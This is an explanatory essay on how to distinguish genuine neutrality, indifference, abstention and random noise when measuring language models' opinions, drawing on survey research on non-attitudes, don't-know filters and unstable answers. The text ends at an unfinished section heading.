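# Telling genuine neutrality from noise when measuring the opinions of language models

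## What a neutral answer from a language model can mean

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further for conversation. People now ask them political and moral questions, so researchers and developers try to measure which way the answers lean. Often the result looks neutral because the model picks "neither agree nor disagree", declines to answer, sets out both sides, or has an average score at the midpoint of the scale. Such a result can mean that the model favours neither side, that it favours one but doesn't state it, or that its answers are so erratic that they cancel out.

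Here, "view" and "lean" describe patterns of behaviour. A model leans towards a side if its answers keep favouring that side across changes in wording, option order and random sampling. This assumes nothing about whether the model experiences anything. Similarly, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) note in a footnote to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that they use "LM opinions" as shorthand and regard the models as reflecting the people involved in designing them.

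### From a question to a score

Researchers usually start with a survey question. Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the researchers could read off the probabilities of the answer letters (A, B, C and so on) and rescale them to sum to one. Other researchers ask the same question many times, sometimes in open-ended form, and classify the written answers. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews both methods and notes that they can give different results. With either method, the evaluator then converts the answers to numbers, such as −1 for "disagree", 0 for "neither" and +1 for "agree", and averages them.

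Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable one. Rewording a prompt can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the order of the answer options moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 in models built on the small Phi-3-mini. An LLM judge is a second large language model that reads a written answer and classifies it.

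How far a judge can be trusted depends on the question it is asked. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), two families of judges agreed 99.3% of the time on which course of action an answer had chosen. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) asked three judges whether pairs of texts were even-handed, and the share judged even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, depending on the judge.

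Scoring rules can also remove abstentions before averaging. Santurkar and colleagues compared refusals separately, and gave a final option such as "Neither" the mean value of the other options. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and retried each refused or unusable item up to ten times. About a third of GPT-4's responses were unusable, mostly because the model disclaimed having political preferences, so its score rests on the remaining answers. The midpoint of a political test is also a convention. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that nobody argues that the zero of such a test is "neutral", and instead defines neutrality by approval from people on opposing sides.

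### States behind the answer

Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020) note in *Capturing Richer Information* that a person who marks the middle of a survey scale may be neutral, uncertain or ambivalent, and that conventional formats make these hard to separate. A neutral answer from a language model has even more possible explanations.

Indifference means rating two options as equally good, so a small improvement to either would settle the choice. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate it with a choice between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag from a runaway trolley. If the bag had a banknote in it, the choice would be easy.

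They contrast this with a trolley problem in which you can save either your mother or 1,000 people. Here the respondent may feel ambivalence, which means seeing strong reasons on both sides, and may still choose one. A respondent who reaches no verdict may be facing incomparability, which means neither ranking one option above the other nor judging them equal. A small improvement, such as raising the 1,000 to 1,001, is then unlikely to settle the choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) traces incomparability to competing utility functions, which are separate scales of value that rank the options differently.

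Principled abstention is declining to take a side under a rule that someone can state and that predicts when the model will abstain. For example, a developer might want a model to describe both sides of contested political questions but answer practical ones directly. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro presented a range of reasonable positions on 98% of political opinion questions but on only 7% of questions about voting, most of which it answered directly. This difference suggests such a rule, though two rates are not enough to establish one.

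A withheld view is a leaning that the model does not state but that shows in its other choices. For example, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports models whose supposedly random picks were often not random.

In the remaining two states, response style and random answering, the content of the question does not affect the answer. A response style is a habit such as agreeing with everything or picking the first option. Models do not always share human habits. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for the human tendency to say yes and found that nearly all the models shifted towards "no", even when the question was reworded to reverse what "no" meant. Random answering depends on neither the content nor the format of the question. It comes closest to what the political scientist Philip Converse called a non-attitude, an answer from a person who has no opinion.

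These states can overlap. A model may lean toward one answer but abstain on principle, or it may be indifferent and pick the first option whenever it has to choose.

### Four models with the same average

An evaluator might test four models on one item, "The government should raise the tax on petrol", with the options "agree", "neither" and "disagree". Each model gets the item 100 times, with "agree" listed first in 50 prompts and "disagree" first in the other 50. Half of the prompts in each group of 50 use the original wording, and the other half use a paraphrase, "Petrol ought to carry a higher tax".

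Model A always answers "neither". Model B picks one of the three options at random. Model C always picks the first option. Model D agrees with the original wording and disagrees with the paraphrase.

| Model | Agree / neither / disagree | Average | "Agree" first | "Disagree" first | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always "neither" | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
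| B: random | about 33 each | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| C: first option | 50 / 0 / 50 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: follows wording | 50 / 0 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

All four models average at or near the midpoint. Model B will rarely hit it exactly. A random answer has a variance of 2/3, so the average of 100 has a standard error of about 0.08 and falls within 0.16 of zero in roughly 95 runs out of 100. The raw counts distinguish A from B, and both from C and D, but C and D have identical totals. To tell those two apart, the evaluator has to record which order and which wording produced each answer.

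Even then, Model A's steady "neither" could reflect indifference, ambivalence, incomparability, abstention or a withheld view. It could also be a response style, such as always picking the middle option. Reversing a three-option scale can't detect that habit because "neither" stays in the middle. Only moving "neither" to one end of the list would reveal it.

Real models come close to some of these rows. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. They calculated that, with the options in their standard order, a respondent who always picked the first one would score +4.36 on the test's social axis, which runs from −10 to +10. After averaging over reversed orders, the score is zero. So the standard correction for format bias also makes a format-driven model look centrist.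 Their smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre even though it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79% of the economic statements, because the directions of its answers matched chance.

Earlier studies ran into the same problem. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put census questions to 43 models. After averaging over the order of the options, they found that base models (those without conversational training) spread their answers almost evenly. Such a model seems to represent whichever group has the most evenly spread answers, and among the political groups in the Pew polls, that group is the moderates. Rozado likewise found base models mostly indistinguishable from a reference that answered at random, but a model he had deliberately tuned towards moderation also scored near the centre.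 He attributed the base models' scores to answers that cancelled out and the tuned model's to consistently moderate answers. Model D is an exaggerated example, but Amayuelas and colleagues attribute most of the variation in their own measurements to how they phrased the request.

### Why a forced choice does not settle the matter

It is worth removing the "neither" option and making the model choose, since this may reveal a withheld lean. Leaving such options in can hide a lot. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of picking a side, and they did so in 48.2% to 100% of stated comparisons.

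Suppose that Model A is truly indifferent. Without the middle option, it has no reason to prefer either side, so its answers should split about evenly, as should Model B's. In 100 forced answers, each model should agree about 50 times, and any count from 40 to 60 would be unremarkable. Asking more often does not help tell the two explanations apart, because both give every answer a probability of one half, which makes any sequence of answers equally likely under either. Random forced choices are therefore no evidence against neutrality. Huang's analysis also assumes that a genuinely indifferent respondent answers each form of a question at chance.

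An even split is also not the only pattern a neutral respondent can produce. Flanigan and Si consider people who resolve forced comparisons randomly, with a bias, or by a fixed priority among their values. Huang's data on moral dilemmas, 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models, suggest that format matters most where a model is close to a tie. The fitted model gives the probability of choosing a particular side as

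σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's stance, which Huang estimated separately from rating scales; m is the pull of the format, with its sign flipping between two versions of the question; and s is how gradually the choice follows the stance. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. A model with a firm stance of 0.8 picks its side more than 99% of the time in both versions. A model with a stance of zero picks that side 88% of the time in one version and 12% in the other. Forced to choose, an indifferent model can look very much like Model C.

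The same formula is a reason for caution about lopsided results, because a slight preference can produce them. Huang's estimates of s ran from 0.03 to 0.95. With no pull from the format, a slight stance of 0.1 would produce 97% agreement if s were 0.03 and 53% if it were 0.95. Near-unanimous forced answers are therefore much better evidence of a preference's direction than of its size.

So an evaluator has to read the free and forced answers together. A steady "neither" followed by an even split fits both indifference and incomparability, and telling them apart takes a small-improvement test. If the model instead picks the same side in nearly every forced answer, across orders and wordings, that points to a lean, possibly slight, that the free answer did not show. Model B looks neutral under a forced choice, but the free format shows that it isn't, because its answers there scatter over all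 three options.

### What a bias audit can get wrong

An auditor who checks only that the average answer is near zero would pass Gemma 3 1B, whose answers carry almost no information about politics. A more careful audit can also fail. One common method is to ask a model separately whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it, then check that the answers are opposite. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off would pass this check, because Huang measured a discrepancy of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to +1, with an interval that included zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied the labels and their order, the answers leaned by +0.42 towards whichever course counted as the affirmative verdict.

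The opposite mistake is to treat toned-down answers as balanced. When Debevc and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, its share of "strongly" answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but its share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

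## Converse's panel and the dispute over unstable opinions

Survey researchers faced this problem with people long before language models. In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center asked the same Americans the same questions about government policy. This kind of survey, called a panel, shows which individuals changed their answers, while separate polls can show only whether the totals changed.

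The totals in the Michigan panel hardly changed, although many individuals changed their answers. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 who would have done so by flipping coins. Philip Converse analysed the panel in a 1964 essay and concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes, a reading he defended in 1970 and afterwards. He thought people who had never considered an issue picked an answer anyway, to oblige the interviewer or to avoid looking ignorant.

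*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) gives two reasons why Converse rejected the obvious alternative, that people had changed their minds. First, the totals stayed about the same, so changes of mind in one direction would have had to cancel changes in the other almost exactly. Second, gradual changes of mind should have made the correlation between people's answers lower over four years than over two, but it was typically just as high. The two-year correlation was about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others and 0 that the earlier answers didn't help predict the later ones.

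### The two-group model

Converse proposed that on any one issue the public consists of two groups. People in one group hold a fixed opinion and give it every time, while people in the other have no opinion and answer as if flipping a coin. His model has no group in between and doesn't allow for people changing their minds.

He tested this on the issue where it seemed most likely to hold, whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. The question was abstract and remote from most people's lives, and little had happened between the interviews to sway anyone who did have a view. Converse separated the respondents who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 from those who didn't. Under his model every switcher is a coin-flipper, so the correlation between switchers' 1958 and 1960 answers should be zero. The non-switchers are a mixture of people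 with fixed opinions and coin-flippers who happened to repeat themselves, and the model predicted a correlation of 0.47 for them. The actual correlations were 0.004 for switchers and 0.49 for non-switchers.

No other issue fitted the model as well. The two correlations might be closer to 0.07 and 0.35 on other issues, and Converse doubted that any of those items would pass a formal test of fit. He attributed the discrepancy to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds. After excluding everyone who gave unstable answers or admitted to having no opinion, he estimated that less than 20% of the electorate held a real view on the private-business question.

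Converse also looked at people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that issue were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty, which was the most stable thing the panel measured. So people who cared about a subject could give stable answers to the questions.

### How many repeats it takes

The arithmetic of the two-group model is simple for a yes/no question. Call the share of coin-flippers r. Half of them will change their answer between two askings, and nobody else will, so the share of respondents who change, D, is

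D = r/2, which gives r = 2D.

If 7 people in 20 change sides, as on Converse's typical question, 70% of the public are answering as if by coin flip. A recent set of surveys found an average D of 0.23, which would put that share at 46% of respondents.

But the same D fits a very different public. Suppose that everyone has a favoured side and gives it with probability p, slipping to the other side the rest of the time. A respondent changes by giving the favoured answer and then the other one, or the reverse, so

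D = 2p(1 − p).

With D at 0.23, p is about 0.87. Everyone in this public has an opinion that leans clearly one way, but reports it a little unreliably.

Asking a third time does not distinguish the two models of the public, because both predict that 65.5% of respondents will give the same answer all three times. Whenever three yes/no answers are not all the same, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. Since each pair disagrees with probability D, the chance of a mixed set is 3D/2, or 34.5%, regardless of what produces the answers.

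Converse's test has a related weakness. Suppose each person has a fixed probability of saying yes and answers afresh each time. Someone who said yes and then no is as likely to say yes the third time as someone who said no and then yes. Among these switchers, the second answer doesn't help predict the third, so the correlation is zero, as it is under Converse's two-group model. If the public is evenly divided, the two models also give the same correlation among non-switchers. This equivalence is exact only for yes/no answers, and Converse's questions had five answer categories. Still, his near-perfect fit is much better evidence that nobody was really changing their mind about private business than that the public consisted of two kinds of people.

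A fourth asking does separate the models, because coin-flippers often split two against two and people with a clear lean rarely do.

| Model, with D = 0.23 | All four answers the same | Three against one | Two against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% flip coins, 54% never change | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| Everyone gives a favoured answer 87% of the time | 57% | 35% | 8% |

The 17% is 0.46 × 6/16, since 6 of the 16 possible sequences of four coin flips are even splits. The 8% is 6p²(1 − p)². Among 200 respondents, that means about 35 even splits under the two-group model and 16 under the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A real public could lie anywhere between these two, with some people at 60%, some at 80% and some who always give the same answer. Measuring that mix would take many more repeats, and people remember questions, get bored and drop out.

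### Vague questions

In an early reply, *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) used Converse's own correlations to argue against him. Achen treated each answer as a true position plus an error, which arises because survey questions and their answer categories are vague. In a simplified version of the reasoning, ρ is the reliability of the question, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, and s is the correlation between people's true positions from one interview to the next. The two-year correlation between answers is then ρs, and the four-year correlation is ρs².

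If both correlations are 0.4, the only solution is s = 1 and ρ = 0.4, which means that true positions have not moved and the instability is entirely in the reporting. Converse was right that the flat correlations rule out changes of mind, but they are as consistent with stable opinions reported noisily as with random answers. Achen concluded that vague questions explained nearly all the inconsistency.

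Achen also estimated how noisy each respondent's answers were. If Converse was right, the noise should be concentrated in a large uninformed group, but Achen found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions. He acknowledged that his estimates for individuals were imprecise, which would hide some of the differences, but thought his conclusion would hold even after a large correction. He also questioned Converse's contrast between the public and politicians. Converse believed that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would keep the same position over two years, but he had to infer this because he had no panel of politicians, and the questions for politicians were worded differently from those for the public.

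In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder extended the argument by averaging many questions on the same broad subject. Averaging shrinks independent errors but preserves a real leaning. If single questions have a reliability of 0.4, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.87. They argued that opinions measured this way are stable across much of the public. Pure coin-flipping cannot explain that stability, because an average of coin flips in one year does not predict the average in the next.

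But a mixed public could also explain this result. Suppose 40% of respondents always take the same side on all ten questions, half of them on the left and half on the right, while the other 60% flip a coin on every question. The coin-flippers' averages fall mostly near the midpoint, the others' are at the extremes, and the correlation between two interviews is again 0.87. A stable average also doesn't show that people have an opinion on any particular question. Someone can reliably favor smaller government and still have no opinion on electric power.

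Converse answered this criticism by arguing that reliability depends on the respondents as well as the question. If a question gets steady answers from people who care about the issue and erratic ones from everyone else, rewriting it won't give the others an opinion. Part of the disagreement is about whether to blame the question or the respondent, since every question is vague to somebody. Smith thought that both camps had made their distinctions too sharp, and that people range from having no idea what a question refers to, through weak or confused feelings, to settled views.

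More recent work still finds noise, but less than Achen's argument required. In *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, Backström and colleagues (2025) split the variation in answers to issue questions into real differences of position, a tendency to agree, effects of the answer format, and random error. Real differences made up 76% on average and random error 23%, with little left for the other two. (This 23% is a share of variance, so it matches the 23% of people who change their answers only by coincidence.) The tendency to agree and the answer format therefore explain little of the noise in these surveys.

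### Conflicting considerations

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman complained that "measurement error" had become a name for whatever researchers couldn't explain. They started from the familiar finding that many people change their answers between interviews. When interviewers returned after six months in 1980, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman argued that most people hold reasons for both sides of most issues, which they called considerations, and answer a survey question from the considerations that happen to come to mind.

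This theory explains where an answer probability comes from. Suppose a person has 15 considerations about a tax, 13 in favour and 2 against, and answers from whichever comes to mind first. That person says yes about 87% of the time, despite having an opinion and understanding the question. The theory also explains why earlier questions affect answers so much. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States. When the interviewer first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the figure rose to 73%, presumably because the first question made people think about fairness.

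The direct evidence comes from a 1987 pilot study, which interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) describes how interviewers asked people what came to mind about three policy questions, either just before or just after they answered. When asked beforehand, nearly everyone had something relevant to say, with an average of about four comments per issue. Over the two interviews, about two-thirds of respondents gave at least one reason on each side. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that most people have no thoughts about the issues.

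The study is weaker evidence that conflicting thoughts cause unstable answers. Its answers were unusually stable, which Zaller and Feldman attribute to the short gap between interviews and to making people talk through the issues. Asking people for reasons may also produce reasons they would never have used. And two people with the same mixture of considerations can differ in stability if they draw on different numbers of them. If 70% of someone's considerations favour one side, they will choose that side 70% of the time when they answer from a single consideration, but 78% of the time when they go with the majority of three. The 1987 data fit the single-consideration rule better, but not conclusively.

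Converse had anticipated a version of this objection. He conceded that evenly torn people would also give random-looking answers, and he suggested a way to tell them from people with no opinion. If the proposal in the question became slightly more or less demanding, evenly torn people should start to favor one side, while people with no opinion should keep answering at random. He thought it absurd to suppose that a question about private business would leave one part of the public perfectly torn and the rest entirely certain, and he was probably right about that item. But the test is useful for other questions too, and it closely resembles the small-improvement test for indifference.

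### Randomness that better wording does not remove

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Libby Jenke and Gary King (2026) blame neither respondents nor questions for most of the instability. They report on 59 surveys, most of which asked people to choose between two hypothetical candidates described by a list of attributes. The same choice came up again after a few similar questions, too soon for anything relevant to have changed, yet people did not notice the repetition. None of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study with this design mentioned it.

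Across 53 of the surveys, 23.0% of respondents on average changed their answer. In a 1948 panel, the earliest that Jenke and King could use, between 11% and 33% of people changed their reported vote choice within a month. If bad questions were the main problem, decades of improvement in survey design should have reduced how often people change their answers, but there is no sign of a reduction.

Jenke and King also tested question wording. They took four items that the American National Election Survey had improved in 2008, for example by splitting a question that asked two things at once, and gave people either the old version or the new one. With the new wording, instability rose a little for two items and fell by slightly more for the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In other experiments, they asked the same priming question before the item both times,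 to bring the same consideration to mind, and this also made almost no difference.

Their explanation is that people are inherently somewhat random, even when they know what they think. To show this, they told respondents only that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice for them and the country. Respondents then chose between A and B for four offices. Picking A all four times gives the best chance of being right on each choice, but 45% mixed their choices. The average over eight versions of the experiment was 50.5%. Many people seem to choose an option about as often as it is likely to be right, which psychologists call probability matching.

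The experiments show that people can choose randomly without being ignorant, but not that this kind of randomness produces the 23%. Respondents made the four choices within a single election, so some may have spread their votes to hedge. In another version, people divided ten votes between the two candidates. Someone who would split them seven to three every time is consistent, but the study treats the split as a sign of randomness.

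The results also don't exclude the older explanations. Jenke and King reject non-attitudes mainly because thousands of earlier studies found meaningful patterns in survey answers, but a public with many coin-flippers could also produce such patterns. Their candidate-choice questions supply all the information, so they are a poor test of how people answer when asked about a policy they have never heard of. Most of their estimates also come from asking twice, so the earlier arithmetic applies. An average D of 0.23 is consistent with a public in which 46% flip coins and the rest never change their answers, and with one in which everyone gives their usual answer 87% of the time.

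Achen's view that vague questions produce unstable answers is still plausible in a different form. Jenke and King found that people almost never changed their answer when asked their gender, but changed it about 26% of the time for a typical candidate choice and 53% of the time for a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. Even the 53% is well below the 86% expected from someone choosing at random among seven points. Answers were less stable when questions were harder, as Achen's theory would predict. Small improvements to wording may fail to make answers more stable because they leave most of the difficulty in place.

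Shifting considerations also remain a possible explanation for unstable answers, and Jenke and King allow that these shifts may be one source of the randomness they call intrinsic. People given the same prime before both askings can still think of different things the second time.

Their evidence does show that attentive people answering clear questions still change their answers. When people had only two seconds to answer, about half changed, as they would if they were flipping coins. With six seconds, 26% did. In a separate comparison of people who chose their own pace, instability levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds. Haste therefore explains part of the noise in the public's answers, but a good deal remains even when people take enough time.

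### What carries over to language models

Most of the limits that kept this dispute open don't apply to language models. An evaluator can ask a model the same question 400 times in separate conversations, so no answer can depend on memory of an earlier one. As long as the developer doesn't change the model in the meantime, a change of opinion can't explain differences between answers, and no respondents drop out. With 400 answers, the estimated probability of a yes has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. That is easily small enough to distinguish 50% from 87% on a single item, without assumptions about how a population divides into groups. Grouping becomes an issue again across many items, and mixture models are one way to approach it.

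The evaluator also controls some of the randomness in a model's answers, which no survey researcher can do. At temperature zero, a model that puts 51% on "yes" and 49% on "no" will answer yes every time and look completely certain. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60–40 split becomes about 69–31, because the setting squares the probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. So a count of repeated answers means little unless the temperature is known.

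Stable answers can also come from a lack of variety. Jenke and King used Anthropic's Claude to simulate 1,500 survey respondents with the same backgrounds as the human respondents, and the simulated respondents changed their answers far less often than the humans did. This does not show that they had firmer opinions than the people they imitated.

A probability near 50% is still ambiguous, for the reason Converse gave. If a model splits evenly on raising the petrol tax, the evaluator can ask about raising it by a penny and tenfold. A model that responds to the substance of the question should move away from an even split on at least one of these. If it stays at 50% throughout, its answers don't appear to depend on the size of the tax, and a non-attitude becomes the better description.

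Human non-attitudes may also affect models through training. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's replies, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer trains the first model to write replies that the second predicts people will favor. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have worked hard on how to combine these judgments without checking whether they are preferences at all. For example, an annotator who gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting probably has no preference about it.

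One proposal is to check whether annotators give the same judgment when an item is repeated later, when it is reworded, and when its options are reordered. These checks miss consistent misunderstandings. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass all of them, even if the developer meant something else.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators did more than add random noise to two sets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Evenly balanced random ratings would have weakened the training signal without biasing it, but a systematic shift could train a model toward views that few of the annotators would repeat if asked again.

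But removing inconsistent people does more than reduce noise. Removing almost any group will flip some close votes, and inconsistent people may also hold different views from the rest. In Jenke and King's surveys, instability was 11 percentage points lower among people over 60 than among those aged 18 to 25. A developer who kept only the most consistent annotators could end up giving older people's views more weight.

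## Don't-know filters, invented issues and the middle option

Survey researchers can discover that people have no opinion by asking them the same question again, but this is slow, so they can also invite people to say so at the outset. A don't-know filter does this with either a separate question about whether the respondent has an opinion or an extra option at the end of the main question. Converse's panel used such a filter. According to Smith, interviewers in 1956 told respondents that they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion on everything, and asked whether they had one before taking an answer. The people whose answers later looked random had therefore already said that they held a view.

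### Who says "don't know" when invited to

Researchers measure the effect of a filter with a split ballot, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported many such experiments in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one, interviewers for the 1974 General Social Survey asked Americans whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. Half the sample could also say they didn't have enough information about the courts. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) compares the results with those of a 1982 repeat.

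| | 1974, no filter | 1974, filter | 1982, no filter | 1982, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" | 6.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| "Not harshly enough", among those who gave an opinion | 84% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

The filter added 22 points to "don't know" in 1974 and about 11 in 1982, but the balance of opinion among everyone else hardly changed. The 1974 increase was typical for its time. Smith puts the usual increase at 20 to 25 points, and in a 1978 experiment the share who didn't place themselves on a liberal–conservative scale rose from 4.7% to 22.4%.

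The steady balance would be surprising if filters mainly removed people who answer at random. Comparing the two halves of the 1974 sample suggests that about 22 people in every 100 would take a side without the filter and say "don't know" with it. If those 22 had chosen at random, each side would have lost about 11 points to the filter. Instead, "not harshly enough" lost 17.6 points and the other answers lost 4.6, nearly four to one. That is too lopsided to be sampling error, and the 1982 figures are even more lopsided. The people the filter removed had been answering much like the people who remained. They may have had weak opinions or repeated what they heard around them, but they weren't answering at random.

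### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Nobody knows how many Americans had an opinion about the courts in 1974, so we can't tell from the experiment which version of the question came closer to the truth. With an invented issue, the true figure is zero. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the area whether the nonexistent "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed, and 33% took a side. Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* reports that the people who took a side split about evenly, so the average alone would have made them look neutral.

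Schuman and Presser did something similar with two real bills that almost nobody could have heard of, and between 26% and 31% of a national sample gave an opinion. When either team offered an explicit way to say "no opinion", the share taking a side fell to about one in ten. Smith, in *Educated Don't Knows*, counts this in favour of filters, because the right result for such a question is that nobody gives an opinion.

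These items give a baseline for how often people answer without an opinion. Suppose that a share *a* of the public has a view on some real issue and states it, while everyone else takes a side anyway with probability *g*. The share who take a side is then

a + (1 − a)g.

If 60% of people take a side and *g* is one-third, as it was for the Public Affairs Act, only 40% have a view.

But this assumes that people without a view are as willing to answer a question about a real issue as one about an invented issue. Results on the courts question suggest otherwise. In 1974, 93% took a side without the filter, which implies that about 90% had an opinion if *g* was one-third. With the filter, 71% took a side, which implies about 68% if *g* was one-tenth. The two estimates should match, because respondents were split at random between the two versions. Perhaps the filter led about a fifth of the public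 to withhold an opinion they did have, or perhaps people without an opinion were much readier to answer about courts than about an act they had never heard of. For 68% to be right, *g* for the unfiltered courts question would have to be nearly 80%. The answer rate on an invented item is therefore better treated as a rough minimum for answering without an opinion than as a rate to subtract from every other question.

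Researchers also disagree about whether people who answer such questions are guessing. One of Schuman and Presser's obscure bills was the Monetary Control Act. Many respondents assumed from the name that it would control inflation, and supported it for that reason. It was actually about bank regulation. Smith's review of non-attitudes reports this kind of inference in several studies, along with some respondents who picked an answer without regard to the subject.

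Political cues have a similar effect. In 1995 the *Washington Post* revived the question about the Public Affairs Act and told respondents that President Clinton wanted to repeal it. This time 43% gave an opinion, and Democrats agreed with Clinton while Republicans did not. A YouGov poll in Britain on the same non-existent act found 9% for repeal and 9% against. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that men were twice as likely as women to answer.

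In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) use their own British study to reject the idea that people answer questions about invented issues by a mental coin flip. They argue that people look for the most likely meaning of the question and then answer according to their party loyalties. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an invented issue, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. Interest made more difference when the interviewer asked about it first, perhaps because someone who has just claimed to follow politics feels obliged to have a view.

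This matters for any test based on repetition, because consistency alone can't rule out a non-attitude on a particular item. Someone who supports whatever sounds anti-inflationary will support the Monetary Control Act every time, and will also give related answers to other economic questions. These answers are stable and meaningful, but they reflect a real attitude to inflation, not an opinion on the act.

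### Whether filters also remove real opinions

The usual argument for filters is that they spare people the embarrassment of admitting ignorance. The psychologist Jon Krosnick made the main argument against them in 1991. Answering a question properly takes work, since the respondent has to interpret it, search memory, combine what comes up and match the result to an option. People who are tired or bored settle for a merely acceptable answer, which Krosnick called satisficing, and "don't know" is about the easiest one available. If so, a filter discourages people who do have opinions from working them out.

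Krosnick and his colleagues tested this in 2002 with nine experiments in three household surveys. No-opinion options appealed most to less educated respondents, to those who put little effort into the interview, and to people answering questions late in the survey. Leaving the options out did not make answers less consistent over time, as it should have if the additional answers came from people with no opinion. The education result is ambiguous, because less educated people may have opinions on fewer political issues. The result for late questions is better evidence of satisficing, because people don't lose opinions during an interview, although the later questions could have been harder.

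A more direct check is to press the people who said "don't know". Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg did this in a 1993 study of Swedish attitudes to nuclear power. Their first question offered a "don't know" option, which 15% chose. Two later questions on the same subject did not offer it, and only 3% and 4% failed to answer. Among people who had first said "don't know", answers to the two later questions correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.82 among everyone else. Their later answers matched their vote in a referendum on nuclear power 76% of the time, compared with 94% among everyone else. Many of them evidently leaned one way, but less firmly than people who had answered the first question.

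Robert Luskin and John Bullock reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2011, but about political knowledge. Factual questions have right answers, so researchers can estimate how many correct replies guessing would produce. When Luskin and Bullock discouraged "don't know" in two national experiments, correct answers to multiple-choice questions rose a lot, but mostly through lucky guesses. On open-ended questions, the gain was real but small. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* also found little partial knowledge behind "don't know".

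I think a difference of subject can explain any conflict between the Swedish and American results, since a person can dislike nuclear power without knowing how many reactors Sweden runs.

Pressing people to pick a side can also produce a lean that wasn't there. Cobb and Nance (2011), in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, asked 663 adults in North Carolina whether they favoured more regional free trade agreements. Of these, 51% chose "neutral", and opponents slightly outnumbered supporters among the rest. When the survey pushed the neutral group to choose, a majority of the whole sample favoured more agreements. The pressed answers must have leaned towards support, because an even split would have left opponents ahead.

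Cobb and Nance doubt that this lean meant much. About three-quarters of the people who never thought about trade had first answered "neutral", and among those who thought about it often, opponents led by about two to one. The word "free" in the question may have swayed people who had no other basis for an answer. Their other evidence is weaker. Most of the people they pressed planned to vote for the Senate candidate who disagreed with them on trade. But among respondents who had given trade some thought, 61% of supporters and 61% of opponents planned to vote for the same candidate, so views on trade didn't predict the vote even where they were probably genuine.

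A filter also lets through some opinions that people are unsure of. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure" (2021)* compares 161 questions from 11 surveys and finds that the share of "don't know" answers explains about half the variation in how confident the other respondents were. On questions where many people say they don't know, those who do answer tend to be unsure as well.

### What people mean by "neither"

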